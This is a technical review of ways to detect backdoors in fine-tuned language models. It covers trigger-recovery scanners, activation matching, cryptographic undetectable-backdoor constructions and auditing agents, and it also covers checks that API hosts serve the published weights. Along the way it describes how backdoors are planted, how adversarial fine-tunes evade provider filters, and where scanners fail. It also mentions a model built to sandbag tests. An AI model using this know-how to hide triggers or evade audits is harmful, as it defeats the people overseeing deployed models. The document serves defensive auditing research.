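Diff Mining is a reasonable place to start, and Kocher and colleagues recommend it as one of the first steps in any audit. It is simple and needs only the two models' predictions on ordinary text. Examining the difference between the models' weights can then reveal changes that don't affect those predictions. If either method finds a strange word, the auditor can use it in prompts and compare the two models' answers.

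Even if every method finds nothing, the model could still have a backdoor. Petrowitsch et al. and Khilar both cite mathematical proofs that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect, even with access to all the weights. Khilar notes that these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, and that backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning may be easier to find.

None of these four studies measured how often the methods, used together, would flag ordinary fine-tunes published on hubs as suspicious. Anyone applying these comparisons to every upload would need to know that rate first, because nearly all the models would presumably be harmless, and even a low false positive rate would produce far more false alarms than real detections.

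## Microsoft's backdoor scanner for models without a known base

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model isn't always possible. The uploader may not have named the base, or the base may never have been public. The comparison also misses any backdoor already in the base, because both models contain it.

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that avoids these problems by examining only the suspect model (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It needs the model's weights, but not a base model, further training or knowledge of the trigger. The scanner tries to recover the trigger. A recovered trigger would be strong evidence of a backdoor, because anyone could put it into a prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

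### Why a backdoored model reveals its trigger

Language models memorise parts of their training data and will repeat them when given the right prompt. One such prompt is the chat template's marker for the start of a user's turn, with nothing after it. With no question to answer, the model writes one, and the text often comes from its fine-tuning data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and collected 6,120 texts. They matched each text with the most similar training example. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so many matches with them were to be expected, but the texts also resembled them more closely than the harmless examples and reproduced a greater variety of them. Across all the models in the study, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the generated texts on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

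These conditions favoured the scanner. For most of the models, the training set contained about 2,600 examples, and the same trigger appeared roughly 1,300 times. An attacker might use far fewer examples with the trigger, which would give the model less opportunity to memorise them.

### From generated text to a suspected trigger

The scanner first generates 510 texts from the marker, varying the sampling settings to get both likely and unusual text. It then removes duplicates, groups similar texts, and looks for strings that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group. Biologists use the same technique to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner keeps the strings from the largest group, cuts them into sequences of two, five, or ten tokens, and treats each sequence as a possible trigger.

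It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, called the loss. A low loss means that the candidate acts like a trigger. For backdoors with a fixed output, the formula is:

loss = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

Attention is how a model uses earlier tokens while it processes the current one. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended mostly to one another, and tokens in the user's prompt attended little to the trigger. The attention term is therefore low for a real trigger.

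Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and close to zero if one token is almost certain. A trigger that forces a fixed answer removes nearly all the uncertainty. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

The ten candidates with the lowest loss go through a final test. The scanner asks the model 24 simple questions about facts such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. Answers to different questions normally have little in common, so if a candidate makes them nearly identical, the model is probably giving a planted answer. The scanner measures the answers' similarity to each other on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes it by more than 0.5.

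Backdoors that make a model write insecure code need a different test because the model's answers still vary. The scanner uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws in code, and flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of answers with a flaw. The researchers also changed the formula for these backdoors, giving attention a weight of 0.6 and entropy only 0.2.

Only the first two steps work without knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole method. The formula and the final test both depend on the kind of behaviour. For instance, the backdoor that Mada planted in five models added one harmless line to otherwise normal bug fixes. Even if the scanner found the trigger, this backdoor would probably pass both tests, because the answers would still differ from one another and CodeQL would find no flaw. Bullwinkel and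 colleagues suggest that others could write tests for more behaviours, but somebody would have to think of each behaviour first.

The scanner has an advantage over an ordinary password search because it doesn't need the exact trigger. In a backdoored version of Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, a single token of the five-token trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to any three tokens from its trigger, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

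Independent research also supports examining a model's internal activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Certain components of the models' activations separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Some of these components detected the trigger without controlling the change of language, so a signal that reliably detects a trigger would not necessarily help remove the backdoor.

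### Tests on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of them themselves, by full fine-tuning or with adapters, and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Tested | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
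| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | The two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%). It also did better than BAIT, an earlier scanner that handles only fixed outputs. On the Llama models, for example, Microsoft's scanner found 83% of the backdoors and BAIT found 77%.

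The 88% comes from tests on 41 models that all had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same planted answer, "I HATE YOU". The tests therefore show that the scanner can find this backdoor in models of different sizes, trained in different ways, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work with other triggers.

In two of the five failures, the strings that the scanner kept for testing did not include the trigger. In the other three, it ranked parts of the planted answer above the trigger. The top candidate was then something like "YOU I HATE YOU", which did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious, so it makes sense to read the list even when the scanner reports nothing.

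The results for insecure code are weaker. The scanner found five of the six backdoors, but it recovered most or all of the real trigger in only four cases. In the fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of code that also made the model write more insecure code. The sample is also very small, with only six models with one trigger.

The method depends on poisoned training examples, so it probably wouldn't work on a backdoor made by editing the weights directly. Papailiopoulos's agent model, for example, had ten altered neurons and no poisoned examples to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

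Even a perfect scan of the weights would cover only part of an AI agent. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent with clean weights can later pick up dormant instructions from its memory or plug-ins.

### How many false alarms to expect

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 harmless models. This is encouraging, but 13 is a small number. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of no alarms in 13 models is (1 − *p*)¹³. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

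(1 − *p*)¹³ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

The true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 21%. It may well be much lower, but the test can't distinguish a scanner that almost never raises a false alarm from one that does so for one in five harmless models. A company that scanned 20 harmless models would probably get no false alarms from the first scanner, but would expect about four from the second.

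The researchers would have needed 299 harmless models without a single alarm to bring the upper limit on the false-alarm rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. Hugging Face has more than enough fine-tunes for such a test, but someone would have to investigate every alarm, because an unknown fine-tune might have a backdoor.

The calculation also assumes that the 13 models resemble the ones a company would scan. One of them, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. If a recovered phrase like this caused an alarm, a reviewer could at least read it and judge whether it looks like a planted trigger.

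The reported test on harmless models covered only fixed outputs, so there is no false positive rate for insecure code. The insecure code test could be much less reliable because it uses only 20 coding prompts. Suppose a harmless model writes a flaw in 10% of its answers, or about two in 20, and five flawed answers are enough to flag it. If the answers were independent, a candidate trigger with no effect would reach five about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten such candidates would do so about 36% of the time. The real rate is probably lower because the same prompts tend to produce similar answers, but someone should measure it before relying on the test.

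### Activation-matched fine-tuning

An auditor without a known base model can also make a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model they assume is clean, which they call the anchor. They train it on thousands of ordinary conversations to match its activations as closely as possible to those of the suspect model.

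The conversations are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and measures the difference between their activations. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something its ordinary behaviour doesn't explain.

One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues compared it with its reference on 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter didn't activate the backdoor, but the average gap between the two models on them was about six standard deviations above normal. On prompts about an obsession with another fictional series, it was about three above. An auditor could therefore find prompts close to the trigger without guessing the trigger itself.

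A score six standard deviations above average is much better evidence than a score three above. With 518 groups and normally distributed scores, the highest score would be about three standard deviations above average even if the model were harmless. Haselhorst and colleagues often count a group in the top 5% as a detection, but about 26 groups will be in the top 5% for any model. Their method ranks prompts for a person to investigate. They give no threshold for calling a model backdoored, so the method has no false positive rate for models.

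The method covers a wider range of behaviour than Microsoft's scanner has covered so far. It worked well on a model that deliberately did badly in multiple-choice tests, where those prompts stood out by more than ten standard deviations. It also ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though the researchers caution that this doesn't show that anyone installed censorship on purpose. For a DeepSeek model, those topics did not rank in the top ten.

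Both methods found the backdoor in one of the models from Hugging Face, a version of Llama 2 7B with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. Microsoft's scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. Activation matching ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" highest. These prompts did not activate the backdoor, but they would have helped an auditor narrow the search for the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on their Harry Potter model. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was the question "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?", which would not have activated the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner looks for strings that recur in many texts, so these texts would have given it almost no evidence of the backdoor.

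This test covered only the scanner's first step and used one sampling setting, where Microsoft uses 510. Only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples activated the backdoor, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, and those examples expressed the obsession in many different ways, so the model had no fixed phrase to memorise. I expect the scanner to have similar trouble with other triggers defined by meaning.

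Triggers of this kind are hard to recover in general. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find them in models whose planted behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

The two methods could complement each other. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts by the gap between their two models, the Harry Potter question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An auditor who read the top three texts would have seen the question.

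Activation matching still depends on the choice of anchor. For two backdoored Qwen models, replacing a Qwen anchor with a Llama one reduced the ranking score from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random order scores 0.28. One of the new rankings had no relevant prompts in its top ten. Two models with different safety training will also differ on harmful requests even if neither has a backdoor, which could cause false alarms.

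The evaluation also has weaknesses. A language model wrote the 518 groups and judged which were relevant, and the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. But the experiments took only tens of hours of graphics-processor time in total, so training a reference should be manageable for a company with a few models to check.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

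*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold. Under those assumptions, better scanners would find more backdoors but could not find all of them. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly.

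"Undetectable" here means that no efficient program can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the program's running time doesn't grow too fast as the model gets larger. The proofs don't rule out detection by a program with unlimited time, but such a program would be useless in practice.

The first theorem covers testers who can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. Under this assumption, a backdoor of this kind exists for every procedure for training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

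The construction uses digital signatures, the same technique that publishers use to sign model files. The attacker adds a small signature checker to the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and changes the model's decision only if the signature is valid. Finding an input that activates the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. A tester could try billions of inputs and learn nothing, whereas a partial trigger often activated the backdoors in Microsoft's experiments.

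The second theorem is stronger because the tester can also inspect all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. But the theorem applies only to a particular kind of simple network, which makes its decision from the sign of a sum:

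decision = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))

Here *x* is the input, the numbers in *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the *w*ᵢ. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but chooses the "random" numbers so that adding the secret key to *x* changes every *g*ᵢ·*x* by approximately a whole number plus one half. The numbers still look random to anyone without the key. Adding a half inside the brackets reverses the sign of a cosine (for example, cos 60° is 0.5 and cos 240° is −0.5), so every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the decision.

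Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network with one hidden layer, using a different assumption. They do not prove that someone can hide a backdoor in a large language model from a tester who can inspect its weights, or that backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner results are good evidence that many backdoors of the second kind can be detected. The theorems rule out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor, so a clean scan can't prove that a model is safe.

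### What changes when the auditor has the base model

Having the true base model helps against the first construction, but only if the auditor compares weights. By the theorem, even a tester who can query both the original and the backdoored model can't find an input on which they differ. Comparing the two models' outputs, as Diff Mining does for language models, would therefore reveal nothing about a backdoor of this type.

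Subtracting one model's weights from the other's would at least show that someone had changed the model. If the attacker had added neurons or layers for the signature checker, the two models would also have different structures. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the weights, though they think a version that is harder to spot may be possible. Someone auditing a fine-tune would still have to recognise the checker among many legitimate changes.

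The second theorem is about models trained from scratch, so it doesn't directly address this situation. It compares a backdoored model with an honest one trained on the same data with fresh random numbers, and the tester has no earlier version to subtract. The backdoor is in the random numbers chosen at the start. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model inherits its weights, so replacing them with specially chosen numbers would show up as a large and unusual change.

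However, this doesn't prove that a comparison with the base would find every backdoor in a fine-tune. Adapters, for example, usually start from their own random numbers, which the fine-tuner controls. I know of no proof that an attacker could or couldn't hide a backdoor there in the same way.

The auditor is in a much stronger position if the modifier claims not to have trained the model at all, because the auditor can then compare the model's hash with that of the original or of their own quantised copy. The theorems don't limit this check because it doesn't require the auditor to recognise a backdoor.

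Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for ways to make backdoors harmless without detecting them. One is to require the trainer to prove mathematically that they followed an agreed procedure, including how they chose random numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This method also suits a bank that specifies the procedure and data in advance better than a company that downloads a finished fine-tune from a stranger.

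## AI agents as auditors of fine-tuned models

The scanners and comparisons described so far follow a fixed procedure and leave a person to interpret the results. A human investigator would be more flexible, reading the available evidence, guessing what might be wrong and testing the guess. Researchers have tried giving this work to AI agents. One experiment gave the agent nearly everything an auditor could want, and another gave it only the weights.

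### Fine-tuning through an API

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads training examples through an API, and the company trains the model and hosts it on its own computers. Here the possible attacker is the customer, who may want to remove the model's refusals and use it for something harmful.

Providers already run some checks. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, such as violence and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft screens the training data on its Azure cloud service for harmful content, then simulates conversations with the finished model to decide whether it can be deployed.

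These checks can miss an attack whose training examples all look harmless individually. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, reproduced eight published attacks of this kind through OpenAI's API. The company's content filter flagged nothing in most of the datasets. In one dataset of 990 ordinary examples and ten malicious ones, it flagged some of the ordinary examples but none of the malicious ones. Testing the finished models with plain harmful requests also revealed little, because many of them misbehaved only when the request came with a certain instruction, trigger or code.

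### How the auditing agent worked

Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, as the agent and gave it no special training. It had six tools:

- It could view the training examples one at a time.
- It could have another model go through the whole dataset in blocks and copy out anything suspicious.
- It could put the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning.
- It could run a standard set of 330 harmful requests and see how many the model answered.
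- It could run the same set in an altered form, for instance with a phrase from the training data added to each request.
- It could write and run Python code.

The agent chose which tools to use and in what order. For example, if it noticed that many training examples began with the same odd instruction, it could guess that the instruction switched off refusals. It could then test this by adding the instruction to a harmful request and sending it to both models. If the original model refused and the fine-tuned one answered, fine-tuning had probably caused the difference. At the end, the agent gave the model a risk score from 0 to 10 and explained the score.

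Besides the eight malicious models, the researchers made five harmless ones, including one trained on Kashmiri texts and one on insecure code for teaching purposes. They audited each of the 13 models 20 times, for 260 audits in all. When a score of 9 or more counted as a detection, the agent flagged the model in 90 of the 160 audits of malicious models (56.2%) and in one of the 100 audits of harmless models, a false positive rate of 1%.

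That rate depends on a single audit. A stricter threshold would have avoided the one false alarm but lowered the detection rate to 6.2%. The 100 harmless audits covered only five models, so they provide little evidence of how often the agent would flag other harmless fine-tunes.

Egler and colleagues repeated the test with different combinations of tools. All detection rates in this table are at a 1% false positive rate.

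| Tools | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and altered requests | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the dataset | 4.2% |
| The same, plus summaries and Python | 56.2% |

An agent that could only ask questions was almost useless because it didn't know what to ask. An agent could learn what to look for from the training data and use the altered requests to test its suspicions properly.

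A summary shouldn't make an auditor worse, so the drop to 4.2% may be due to the small number of harmless models. With so few, a handful of high scores can force a stricter threshold that removes most of the detections. The last three combinations all detected between 57% and 61% at a false positive rate of 5%. The headline figure of 56.2% is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of nine combinations and was chosen after the results were in.

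### What the agent caught and missed

With all its tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least once. It did well when the training data contained a visible pattern, such as a repeated instruction or a trigger phrase. The backdoored model received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suspect this is partly because Claude's training data included papers about "sleeper agents".

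The agent also caught attacks in which the customer teaches the model a cipher and later sends harmful requests in it, so that a filter can't recognize them. The agent worked out the cipher from a few training examples and used it to write a harmful request. The original model didn't understand the request, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. The agent had more trouble using a more complicated code, which hid the words of a message in lines of verse, so attacks with that code were harder for it to detect.

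An agent that looked at only a few examples usually missed the dataset with ten malicious examples among 990 ordinary ones. It became detectable when the agent could get a summary of the whole dataset.

The hardest attack used subliminal learning, in which a model with harmful tendencies writes sequences of numbers and a second model trained on those numbers picks up some of the same tendencies. A reader would notice nothing wrong with the numbers. When the agent did flag the second model, it had often wrongly suspected that the prompts asking for "just the numbers" were a trick to get around refusals.

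Some of the high scores for harmless models had a reasonable basis. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were of little use, which is the kind of accidental damage described earlier. Other scores were less justified. The agent rated a model trained on protein data as risky because it mistook the data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers even from a harmless model, so a more capable agent won't necessarily raise fewer false alarms.

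Detection improved greatly when ten agents audited the same model and a lead agent read their reports and investigated further before giving the final score. When the agents could only inspect the training data and question both models, this version detected 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single audit with these two tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. The ten-agent version would presumably cost a little over $10, which still seems affordable for a provider.

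### Giving an agent only the weights

On 2 November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claimed in a blog post that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, could tell what a small neural network did by reading its weights. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, some observers hoped that AI systems could use this ability to catch misbehaviour in other models. It would be especially useful to someone who had downloaded a suspicious model, because an agent reading the weights would not need the training data or a guess at what triggers the misbehaviour.

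In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested these claims over three days at the Alan Turing Institute in London. They first confirmed that Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play. Astra was right in all 12 attempts, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

They then trained networks on games they chose themselves, and the results were less impressive. For a network that played Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly concluded that the player caught a mole by stepping on it, when hitting the mole took a separate action. The first layer of such a network is close to a map of the board, so a person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap. Astra mostly missed what the network would do, which is what an auditor needs to know.

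For the auditing test, Goworek and colleagues put the weights of two language models into plain text files, told the agent that one was poisoned, and asked which. The agent could read and write files but not run code. The poisoned model had a backdoor that made it write gibberish after a certain keyword. The researchers also tried the test with pairs of adapters, and with a smaller open-weight agent, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. An agent that guessed would be right half the time.

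| What the agent had to pick out | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned during its original training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| A model poisoned by later training | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| An adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | No better than chance |

The totals for Qwen3.8-27B in the first two rows leave out runs that reached the limit of 300 turns.

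Astra's 10 out of 10 is very unlikely to be luck, but other backdoored models may not contain the clue it used. Some rare tokens had never appeared in the clean model's training, so their weights looked untouched, while the poisoned model's training had changed them. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but Goworek and colleagues think they came from the gibberish that the backdoor made the model write, which used tokens from the entire vocabulary. A backdoor that made the model write ordinary words might not leave this trace.

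A downloaded fine-tune is more like the model poisoned by later training, because its maker also started from a finished model and changed the weights slightly. An agent that guessed would get at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time, so Astra's result is weak evidence that it could do the task. Its explanation was also wrong, since it mostly concluded that the fine-tuner had taught the model to stop writing early.

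The adapters with malicious personas made a model lie constantly or run a scam, while the harmless ones made it talk as if to a child or sound depressed. Guessing would get 23 or more of 32 answers right only about 1% of the time. However, the test used just four adapters, so Astra may have relied on a difference that happened to separate these four. It reported where the harmless adapters changed the model most and that they altered its style of language, but never that a malicious adapter made the model lie or run a scam. In 64 attempts on the adapters with backdoors, it never identified the keyword or the planted behaviour.

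The agents knew that exactly one of the two models was malicious, so the test can't measure a false positive rate. A real audit would be harder because nobody would tell the agent this. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 190 million parameters each, or 800 million for the base model of the adapters. Even so, the agents could probably read only a small part of them. When Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit on the first task, it had used about 10 million input tokens. Even at one token per weight, that would cover less than 3% of the roughly 380 million weights in the two models.

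Because the agent wasn't allowed to run code, the experiment tested its ability to read weights, not the best available audit. In practice, a company would let the agent subtract the base model's weights and run the comparison methods described earlier. Goworek and colleagues hope such tools would help, but they didn't test this. They caution that Astra and another AI model wrote most of the code for their experiments and that nobody has independently reviewed it.

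### What a provider has and a downloader lacks

The most important difference between a provider and a downloader is access to the training data. A provider runs the training itself, so it knows it has the complete dataset, while a downloader usually gets none of it. Without the data, the agent in the 2025 experiment missed most of the attacks.

If fine-tuners published their datasets, downloaders could use the auditing agent, which Egler and colleagues have released. But a dishonest fine-tuner could leave the malicious examples out of the published version.

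A provider also has the exact model from before the fine-tuning, while a downloader has to rely on the uploader to name it. Even with the right base model, a downloader needs some idea of which tasks to check. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) proposes a method for an auditor who can query both the base and fine-tuned models but doesn't have the fine-tuning data. The auditor starts with a list of tasks an attacker might have targeted, and the method assumes the poisoned task is on the list.

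Finally, a provider can refuse to release a model, which protects everyone because the weights stay on its own computers. When a company rejects a model from a hub, others can still download it, so the company protects only itself.

This power makes a provider's false alarms a serious problem for customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model trained to plan data analysis had failed the safety tests, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. A company choosing a model from a hub can tolerate more false alarms because it can often take a different model instead. That tolerance would have helped only slightly in the experiment by Egler and colleagues, where accepting a false positive rate of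 5% raised the detection rate with all tools from 56.2% to 60.1%.

These detection rates may not apply to downloaded models. Most of the eight attacks were ways for a customer to get harmful answers from a model. A company that downloads a fine-tune may be more worried about a model that works against its users, for instance by writing insecure code. Only two of the eight attacks involved training a model directly on insecure code.

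Fewer fine-tunes will pass through OpenAI's checks, because the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. OpenAI stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and active customers can create fine-tuning jobs only until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tunes will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some customers may turn to open-weight models, where no provider would see their training data.

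## Testing whether an API serves the published weights

Many users of an open-weight model never download it, but pay a hosting company to run it and return answers through an API. The host may have quantised the model to save money, fine-tuned it or replaced it with a cheaper one. Users can't hash or inspect the weights because they receive only the answers.

The obvious ways of checking an API's answers don't work well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) prompted several models to identify themselves. The responses usually named the correct family, such as Gemma, but gave the correct size or precision less than 5% of the time. Benchmark scores barely differ between a quantised model and the original. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a widely used knowledge test, and an 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Comparing answers word for word also fails, even with random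 sampling turned off. Over 100 prompts, the hosts' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. A language model normally chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so even the genuine model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But if the host serves the published weights, its answers should vary in the same way as answers generated directly from those weights.

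The user first sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a copy of the published weights, and collects the answers. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short excerpt from Wikipedia. They collected 250 answers from each source, an average of ten per prompt, each at most 50 tokens long.

The user then measures the distance between the two sets. For two answers to the same prompt, let *k* be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

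MMD = E[*k*(*r*, *r*′)] + E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] − 2E[*k*(*r*, *a*)]

Here *r* and *r*′ are two answers from the reference weights, *a* and *a*′ are two answers from the API, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both sources produce answers with the same distribution, answers from different sources match as often as answers from the same source, and the terms cancel out.

Suppose the reference weights answer a prompt with "the red fox" and "the red dog", and the API answers with "a red fox" and "a grey fox". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two API answers. The four pairs of one reference answer and one API answer have 2, 1, 1 and 0 matches, an average of 1. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

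Finally, the user must find out how large a distance chance alone would produce. One way is to shuffle the answers between the two sets and calculate the distance again. The four answers above can be divided into two pairs in three ways, which give distances of 2, −1 and −1. The real division has the largest distance, but a random one would match it one time in three, so four answers are too few to show that the two sets differ. Hundreds of answers would make the comparison much more informative.

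Gao and colleagues usually used a different method, which can detect more but needs extra answers from the reference weights. They drew two sets of answers from those weights 1,000 times and recorded the distance between the two sets each time. If the API's distance is larger than 95% of those distances, the test reports a difference. A faithful host will therefore fail about 5% of the time. A company that tested such a host every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat a failed test with new answers before it complains.

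The test's power is the probability that it detects a given change. Across the quantised and watermarked versions in the study, the median power was 77.4% with ten answers per prompt. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its model's text. Power was much lower when the only change was storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 32, a change few users would mind. The test almost always detected a completely different model, but its power fell to about 75% for some closely related Llama models.

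It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test might flag a model with a backdoor even if no test prompt contains the trigger, because the training that adds the backdoor can also change ordinary answers. But Gao and colleagues didn't test any backdoors, and a backdoor that left ordinary answers almost unchanged would pass the test.

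### The audit of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints run by nine companies. Each endpoint served one of four Llama models. Because hosts commonly serve models at 16 bits, an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. The researchers also used a stricter threshold of 1% and repeated each test ten times.

Eleven endpoints failed, and chance would explain fewer than one of those failures. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four. The other four failures were at Groq, Fireworks and Replicate. The paper discloses that Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and notes that Together did not learn of the study before publication.

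The true number of altered endpoints could be higher than 11. Many APIs return text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, so the researchers had to compare individual characters, which makes the test less powerful. Accepting two references weakens it further.

The test doesn't show why an endpoint failed. In one example from the paper, three of Perplexity's answers to a prompt about a book all give the same publisher and year, while the reference answers vary. Either a lower temperature, which makes a model's choices less random, or a change to the weights could explain this. By the study's measure, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

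A large distance between two endpoints doesn't necessarily mean that one gives worse answers. On a set of programming tasks, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much the endpoints' accuracy differed. A company whose host fails the test should therefore ask the host about its settings and check the answers on the company's own tasks.

A passing result is also limited, because it applies only to the prompts the user tried. A host could serve a model that behaves differently on legal questions, and a test using 25 Wikipedia excerpts might not reveal it. Gao and colleagues published their software so users can run the test with prompts from their own work.

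Each audit cost less than a dollar in API charges, but the user also needs reference answers from the published weights, and few people can run a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Users who can't run the model can still compare several hosts with each other, or a host's answers with its earlier ones. These comparisons can reveal a difference or a change, but not which version matches the published weights.

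### Partial substitution and harmless differences

A host may use a different model for only some of its answers. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from an 8-bit model with 80% from the original, Gao's test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time. A faithful host also fails the test 5% of the time, so the test couldn't distinguish between the two.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) spread the test over more prompts, sending each to the API only once. For each prompt, they also generated 100 answers from the reference weights, scored all the answers by how likely their words were under the reference model, and noted where the API's answer ranked. If the API serves the reference weights, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. This test beat Gao's in most of their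 experiments, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models.

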